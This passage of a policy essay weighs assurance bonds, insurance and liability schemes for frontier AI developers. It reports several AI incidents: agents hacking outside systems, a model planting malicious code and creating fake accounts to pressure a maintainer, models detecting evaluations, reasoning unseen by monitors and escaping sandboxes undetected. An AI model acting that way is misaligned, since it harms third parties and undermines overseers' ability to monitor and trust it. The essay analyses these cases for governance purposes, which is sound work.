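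The bill does not require a developer to carry insurance, post a bond or otherwise show that it could pay. This is a serious omission, since the institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns of harm too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. Strict liability makes it easier to win a case, but the developer could still be unable to pay the damages. Joint liability adds to the money available only if another frontier developer helped create the model.

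One clause of the bill could even make it harder for developers to get insurance. It cancels any contract term that requires someone else to indemnify or defend a frontier developer against liability under the act, so that developers can't pass the cost on to their customers. An ordinary liability insurance policy contains such a term. The institute's summary presents the clause as protection for smaller companies that use the models, so the institute probably didn't intend to cancel insurance, but a legislature that adopted the bill should exempt insurers explicitly.

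### Charging for disasters before they happen

After the worst disasters, there might be no working court, or nobody left to bring a case. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes charging developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil would have the court make the developer compensate them and also pay punitive damages for the risk that a similar system could have hidden its intentions until it could do far more harm.

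Charging developers for near misses works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster. Charging $10 billion for each near miss would make developers pay for the full risk, and a large developer could afford it. With only ten near misses per disaster, the charge would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay.

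Developers might also respond by preventing embarrassing small accidents without making a disaster any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal. He would award these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. A court would have to judge how much those precautions would reduce the larger risk and estimate the size of a disaster that never happened.

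American law would have to change first. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent exists for basing them on harm that didn't occur. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. Even then, the money would normally go to the people who won the earlier lawsuit, so it would not be available to victims of a later disaster.

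Weil's other main proposal, compulsory insurance, is more like an assurance bond. A developer would need one policy before training an advanced model and another before deploying it. The required cover would increase with the dangerous capabilities the developer expected the model to have or, at the deployment stage, those that tests had found. A developer that could not find an affordable policy could not go ahead, so the decision would no longer rest only with executives who might underrate the danger.

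To set the required cover, regulators would have to estimate the maximum harm each system was likely to cause. This is essentially the same problem as setting the worst-case amount of a bond, and Weil acknowledges that solving it would probably require better methods for evaluating models. Because insurers are already reluctant to cover AI, a strict requirement could also act as a ban on the most capable models, much as an unaffordable bond would.

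*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes that the government provide the insurance. Developers would have to join and pay fees based on the risk they create. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk in surveys designed to reward honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research, with public money added to developers' own contributions. Like Weil's punitive damages, the fees would charge developers for the risk of disasters after which nobody could sue, but they could be collected before any near miss. The drawback is that taxpayers would have to pay for any damage the fees didn't cover.

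### How the proposals compare with an assurance bond

| Proposal | Is the money in place beforehand? | Does the amount follow the worst case? | Must the developer prove safety to get money back? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance bond | Yes | Yes | Yes | The developer |
| AI risk bond | Yes | No | No, the money belongs to investors | Investors |
| AI catastrophe bond | Yes | No, it depends on what developers will pay | No, but a better safety score lowers the coupon | Investors |
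| Shared residual liability | No | No, it follows the actual damage | There is no deposit | The developer, then its competitors |
| Model liability bill | No | No, it follows the actual damage | There is no deposit | The developer, then victims if it can't pay |
| Weil's punitive damages | No | Partly, through the court's estimate of the risk | There is no deposit | The developer, after a near miss |
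| Weil's compulsory insurance | Yes, as an insurer's promise | Largely, through estimates of maximum harm | No, but it must persuade an insurer before it starts | The insurer |
| Trout's government program | Yes, as a government promise | The fees follow the estimated risk | No | The government, partly funded by fees |

The proposals that secure money before any harm occurs shift most of the loss from the developer to someone else, while those that leave the loss with the developer don't ensure that the developer can pay. An assurance bond would secure the money in advance and leave the loss with the developer, provided that the developer could raise the money.

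Nobody appears to have published a proposal for frontier developers to post a refundable bond sized to the worst case. The closest is *Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model of how people could take part in governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In the model, an organization that deploys an agent would post a bond and lose money from it if an authorized run caused verified harm.

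Unlike an assurance bond, this bond applies to the organization that uses the agent, which may know much less about the underlying model than its developer does. Another difference is that it caps the organization's liability at the amount of the bond, as long as the agent stays within its authorized limits. The cap gives organizations a reason to join the scheme and keep their agents under control, but if an agent followed all the rules and still did more damage than the bond covered, the victims would have to seek the rest of their compensation from another source.

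## Working through a bond for a frontier AI developer

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so frontier AI meets one condition for a bond better than most activities do. It also has no long record of damage from which to set a tax or an insurance premium. Whether money could repair the harm, and whether anyone could trace it in time, depends on which harm the authority has in mind. The illustrative calculations below reuse the gap of three percentage points from the solvent example and assume that the developer deposits cash.

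### Choosing the act to bond

The solvent firm had to post its bond before it shipped its first drum. An AI model has no single moment like that, because its developer trains it, uses it inside the company, releases it to customers and sometimes publishes its weights.

| Act that requires the bond | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The money is in place before the model can do anything | Small training runs that produce a dangerous model |
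| Internal use | It covers the developer's own AI agents | Theft of the model before its first use |
| Release to customers | Everyone can see the date | Everything that happens inside the company beforehand |
| Publication of weights | It applies when the developer loses control for good | Every model that stays on the developer's own servers |

A bond on training requires a way to identify dangerous models before anyone knows what they can do. The Future of Life Institute's model liability bill uses a computing threshold, which is easy to check but measures the computation that went into a model, not the harm it could do. The bill treats development, training and release alike as abnormally dangerous. A liability law can be that broad because a developer pays nothing under it until somebody is hurt, whereas a bond costs money from the first day.

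Release is the easiest act to observe, but a bond required only at release would come too late. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how AI agents used internally at OpenAI spent several days gaining unauthorized access to OpenAI's own computers and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A bond that applied only to released models would not have covered this. Internal use also matters more as developers rely on AI to build its successors, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as making this the core of its business plan.

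The authority should therefore require the bond before a model can first act on computers outside a sealed test environment, whatever the developer calls that stage. It could raise the amount before a public release and again before the developer publishes the weights. There would still be no bond in place if someone stole a copy of the model while it was sealed. Since only the developer would know when the model first got outside access, the authority would need the right to inspect the developer's logs.

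The bond should cover the developer as a whole, not each model separately. Otherwise, a company with five models in use would need five deposits against what might be the same attack on the same power grid. The authority would recalculate the amount with each new model and raise it only if that model made a worse outcome possible.

### What three bonds would cost

The smallest of the three harms is $1 billion of property damage, the threshold for catastrophic property damage in the Future of Life Institute's bill. There is credible evidence that a model could attempt something on this scale. In July 2026, during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people use. Such an attack can spread to everyone who installs the software.

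The second harm is a $125 billion disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman uses as a benchmark for an AI attack on infrastructure. The authority would need engineers to explain, step by step, how a model could cause that much damage. The third harm is human extinction.

| Harm | Bond | Carrying cost per year | Compared with Anthropic's cash of about $210 billion | Compared with a small developer's assets of $500 million |
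|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | $1 billion | $30 million | 0.5 percent | 2 times |
| Disaster on the scale of Katrina | $125 billion | $3.75 billion | 60 percent | 250 times |
| Human extinction | No finite amount | No finite amount | More than all of it | More than all of it |

The $210 billion is a rough sum of the $131 billion Anthropic already had and the $79 billion or so it received, before fees, from its share offering in November 2026. The offering raised about $81 billion in total, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, but existing shareholders sold a few of the shares.

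Anthropic could therefore deposit $125 billion, but would have only $85 billion left. Ortutay reports that the company has committed to spend $70 billion on computing in the next 12 months and $900 billion over the coming years. Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. Anthropic would soon have to raise more money unless its sales grew quickly.

The bond looks much smaller relative to the company's market value. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading. A $125 billion bond is about 7 percent of that. But an authority that relied on this value would be accepting a self-bond, with the usual weakness that a disaster could destroy the wealth behind it. The value can also fall without a disaster. According to the same article, it fell from $2.01 trillion earlier that day,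 a loss within hours of about $260 billion, or about twice the size of the bond.

The carrying cost of $3.75 billion a year is about 5 percent of what Anthropic must spend on computing in the next 12 months, and close to the $3.9 billion of cash flow that Mowshowitz reports for the first half of 2026. The cost could be higher, because a developer may expect a much better return from computing than from an escrow account. If the gap between those returns were 15 percentage points, the same bond would cost $18.75 billion a year, although part of that gap is compensation for risk.

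The small developer could not post even the $1 billion bond without a surety. A loss of that size would equal more than 40 percent of the American surety industry's underwriting profit in 2024, and no surety has a record from which to price the bond. Investors would not cover the full amount at first either, since the catastrophe bonds proposed in AI Frontiers are expected to start at no more than $500 million for the whole industry.

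### Why extinction breaks the design

An authority could not easily dismiss extinction as pure conjecture. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk at between 10 and 25 percent. These opinions don't establish how extinction would happen, but an authority that must size the bond to the largest plausible loss can hardly ignore one that the developer's own chief executive considers plausible.

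If the authority values each life at $10 million, a bond covering the deaths of all 8.2 billion people alive comes to $82 quadrillion, or about 47,000 times Anthropic's market value. That figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and counting them could justify a sum a thousand times larger. No developer could deposit either amount, because money is a claim on what living people produce, and they don't produce that much.

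The bond would also have nobody to pay, since an extinction would leave no victims to compensate and no authority to compensate them.

Deterrence fails too, which is more surprising, because the threat of losing money normally works even if the money could never repair the damage. Let V be everything the developer's owners would lose in an extinction, including their lives and all their wealth. If a precaution cuts the chance of extinction from p to q, it is worth this much to them:

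(p − q) × V

Putting $1 billion of the owners' money in escrow leaves V unchanged. They would lose that money whether it was in escrow or in the company's own account, so the bond gives them no further reason to pay for the precaution. The threat of forfeiture works for ordinary accidents because the owners survive and want to keep their money.

The owners already have a strong reason to avoid their own deaths. But they may still take too much risk, because V includes their own lives and fortunes but not those of the other 8.2 billion people. A bond is meant to make a firm count other people's losses, and it can't do that for this harm.

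After a disaster larger than Hurricane Katrina but short of extinction, survivors would need the bond money and the developer's owners would mind losing it, but nobody can afford a bond that large. A $16 trillion bond, enough to cover another coronavirus pandemic in the United States, would cost $480 billion a year to maintain, and its face value is about nine times Anthropic's market value.

### Taking the money after a near miss

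One reply is to charge developers for near misses, while money still matters. Weil would have courts do this, and a bond authority could do it more quickly because it already holds the deposit. The authority would publish a list of events, such as a model breaking into an outside company's computers, and deduct a fixed sum for each.

The authority would have had several incidents to judge in 2026. Besides the Hugging Face attack, O'Keefe and Winter mention an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, Anthropic agents that ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and a Google Gemini model that broke out of a third party's test environment and hacked several companies. Some of these incidents caused real damage, which the developer would pay for in the ordinary way. The near-miss charge would be added to that payment because the incident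 revealed a risk of something worse.

AISI's July 2026 test shows how hard the rulings could be. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody suffered real harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

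Anthropic trained the model, but AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were switched off. If Anthropic forfeited money over this, other developers would have a reason to keep outside testers away from their models. The authority should exempt near misses in authorized outside tests from forfeiture but use them as evidence when the developer asks for a refund.

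A developer might object that the model had treated its victims as part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulated form and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation, and a bond authority should do the same.

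Setting the charge is harder. If there were a million near misses for every extinction, a charge that reflected the full loss would be $82 billion per near miss, more than Anthropic raised in its share offering. The authority would have to ignore the size of the loss and pick a penalty that developers would notice and could pay.

The penalty must also not encourage developers to hide incidents. Outside researchers found the RubyGems attack only months after it happened. Suppose a developer would forfeit $20 million for reporting an incident, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will discover the incident if it hides it. The penalty for being caught hiding it must then exceed $100 million, or hiding it will be cheaper on average.

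Near-miss forfeiture is the best of the replies because it means the owners can lose money while they are still alive. It works only if the worst disasters come with some warning. A model that behaved well until it could succeed at causing a disaster would give no warning, and the developer would keep its deposit until the disaster happened.

### The bond as a brake or a research fund

The $125 billion bond's carrying cost of $3.75 billion a year would slow the industry to some extent, which is another defense of a huge bond. But a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one, and a company that expects to dominate a trillion-dollar market may treat another 5 percent on its computing bill as a cost of business. A government that wants slower development can limit training directly or tax computing. A tax would put the $3.75 billion into the public budget, while the public would get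 little of the bond's carrying cost, which is mostly income that the developer never earns.

Perrings's main argument for bonds was that they would pay for research. According to AI Frontiers, frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. If a developer could get back a tenth of the $125 billion bond, it would save $375 million a year, which might be enough to double that spending. The $1 billion bond would encourage research much less, since getting half of it back would save only $15 million a year.

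A worst-case bond gives a developer no credit for making a disaster less likely, which is the aim of much AI safety research, just as it gives a deep-water driller no credit for a blowout preventer. The bond would reward measures that limit how much a model can do, such as keeping it away from the control systems of power stations. Those measures are useful, but the bond would give the developer no added reason to study why its models misbehave.

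If the bond covered extinction, a developer would get a refund only if research ruled extinction out entirely. Any remaining chance, however small, would leave the bond too large for anyone to post.

### What evidence could earn a refund

A year without an accident is poor evidence that a product is safe if the product changes every few months. The solvent that the firm sold in its eighth year was the same compound it had tested in its third, but an AI developer replaces its models so often that its clean record may come from a model nobody uses any more.

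The obvious alternative is behavior in safety tests, which developers would probably offer first. The solvent firm could run trials at 300 sites and draw conclusions about the rest because soil behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may behave differently when tested. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that AISI published in December 2026.

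Suppose a developer submits 1,000 test runs in which its model did nothing wrong, but in all but 40 the model considered whether it was being tested. If all 1,000 runs represent normal use, the panel can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 percent of cases. If only the 40 are informative, the panel can rule out only rates above about 7 percent. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, because a model that considers whether it is being tested won't always act differently as a result. A refund of hundreds of millions of dollars could depend on which figure the panel uses.

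Developers have not yet settled how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. Anthropic's own review found that this awareness shaped some real choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. At a refund hearing, improved training would support returning money, but awareness of the test would not.

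The panel should therefore give bad test results more weight than good ones. It learns something bad about a model that attacks real people during a test, but it learns much less from perfect behavior, at least until the developer can show that the model behaves the same way when nothing suggests it is being tested.

A developer could argue instead that it would catch any misbehavior in time. It might use a second AI system to review the first one's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such monitoring as essential because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. But in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

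One reason is that models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was on problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested lacked its safeguards and refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A refund panel could therefore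 give some credit for monitoring combined with a strong sandbox, but not for monitoring alone.

Osborne and Barez (2026) argue in *Flying blind into the AI age* that researchers urgently need better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI. Until those tools exist, the most convincing evidence will be about what a model can reach and whether it is still running. Engineers can check that a developer has cut a model's connection to outside computers, and can try to get around the barrier. A developer can also retire a model completely and delete or lock away its weights. Unlike a solvent in an aquifer, a model that nobody has copied stops acting when its owner switches it off, though any malicious code it planted may remain.

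### Misuse, copies, rivals and rich firms

A customer may cause the harm, rather than the model acting on its own. If a criminal used the model to attack a hospital, the developer would argue that the criminal should pay. The authority should still be able to draw on the bond, because the developer chose the safeguards and the criminal will rarely have the money. The developer could then try to recover its loss from the criminal.

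No developer can prevent all misuse. A British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a general method of doing so had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase, so developers can make misuse harder. The authority would have to show that the model made a real difference to the attack. Otherwise, developers would pay for crimes that a search engine could have helped with just as much.

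Published weights are harder to deal with, because the developer can't switch off the copies. A $1 billion bond that lasted five years, like the liability in the Future of Life Institute's bill, would cost $150 million, almost a third of the small developer's assets. For such a company, that would be close to a ban on publishing. The authority could soften this by requiring the bond only for models that tests show can cause the harms it covers. That is reasonable, since a bond for a harmless model protects nobody, but users may later add abilities that the published version lacked. If someone steals the weights, the authority should treat them as published from that day.

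Foreign competition is a strong objection to the largest bonds. If American developers had to post $125 billion and foreign ones did not, the Americans would give up money equal to several percent of their computing budgets. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic already warns investors extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Friedman's worry about who would acquire a bankrupt developer's staff and technology also applies to foreign competitors.

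The best answer to the competitive objection is to require the bond from anyone who sells access to a model in the country, wherever the developer is based. This puts local and foreign developers on equal terms in that market. The Future of Life Institute's bill similarly covers models that people can use from within the state. The requirement wouldn't cover a foreign company that uses its model only internally or publishes weights without doing business in the country, so there would be no bond to draw on if one of those models caused a disaster. The competitive objection is much weaker for a $1 billion bond, since its $30 million cost is about 0.04 percent of what Anthropic will spend on computing in a year.

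A bond can also protect rich companies from new competitors, and those companies might even lobby for a bigger one. Most small AI companies could be exempt because they build products on other developers' models. A small company that trained its own frontier model could start with a few vetted customers and a $100 million bond, which would cost $3 million a year to carry, and increase the bond as its business grew. One reason to keep the bond modest is that a company that couldn't afford a wider release might have a safer model than its richer competitors.

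### The bond that survives

A narrower bond could still be useful if it covers harms that people can trace, repair and survive. The best candidates are cyberattacks and other unauthorized actions by a developer's models, whether or not a customer directed them. The bond would pay to repair property and computer systems and to treat people injured as a direct result. It would not cover extinction or a pandemic. Governments need to address those risks by limiting what developers may build and release, because a deposit would give the false impression that somebody had paid for the risk.

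The bond could be $1 billion for a developer whose models are open to the public, $400 million if only vetted customers can use them, and $100 million if they stay inside the company. These figures are policy choices, and none is a worst-case amount. The developer would remain liable for everything above the bond. A developer that moved from public release to vetted customers would save $18 million a year, so the tiered amounts would preserve some of the reward for limiting what a model can do.

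This is a weak incentive for a company as rich as Anthropic, which could pay a $1 billion claim without a bond. Victims would mainly benefit from being paid faster and from having a claim on money that the company couldn't spend on computing first. The bond would matter much more for a developer with $500 million, which could otherwise cause $1 billion of damage and leave half of it unpaid. Once there is evidence of larger losses, the authority could ask the largest developers for larger bonds, which would cost them $300 million a year for each additional $10 billion.

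Two kinds of event would trigger a payment. If an attack did more than, say, $10 million of damage and the authority showed that the developer's model had contributed materially, the developer would forfeit the cost of the damage, whether or not it had been careless. The Future of Life Institute's threshold of $1 billion would be far too high, because the bond would pay nothing after an $800 million attack. For a near miss outside an authorized test, the developer would forfeit $20 million if it reported the event within a few days and more than $100 million if it hid the event. The developer would have to top up the bond after either payment.

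For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the bond should last until two years after the model is retired, to allow time to discover planted code and unnoticed break-ins. Keeping the full amount on deposit for those two years would cost $60 million. For published or stolen weights, the bond should last at least five years, and longer if people are still using the model to cause harm. Because one deposit covers all of a developer's models, a company that keeps releasing new ones would not get the last of its money back until after it had left the business.
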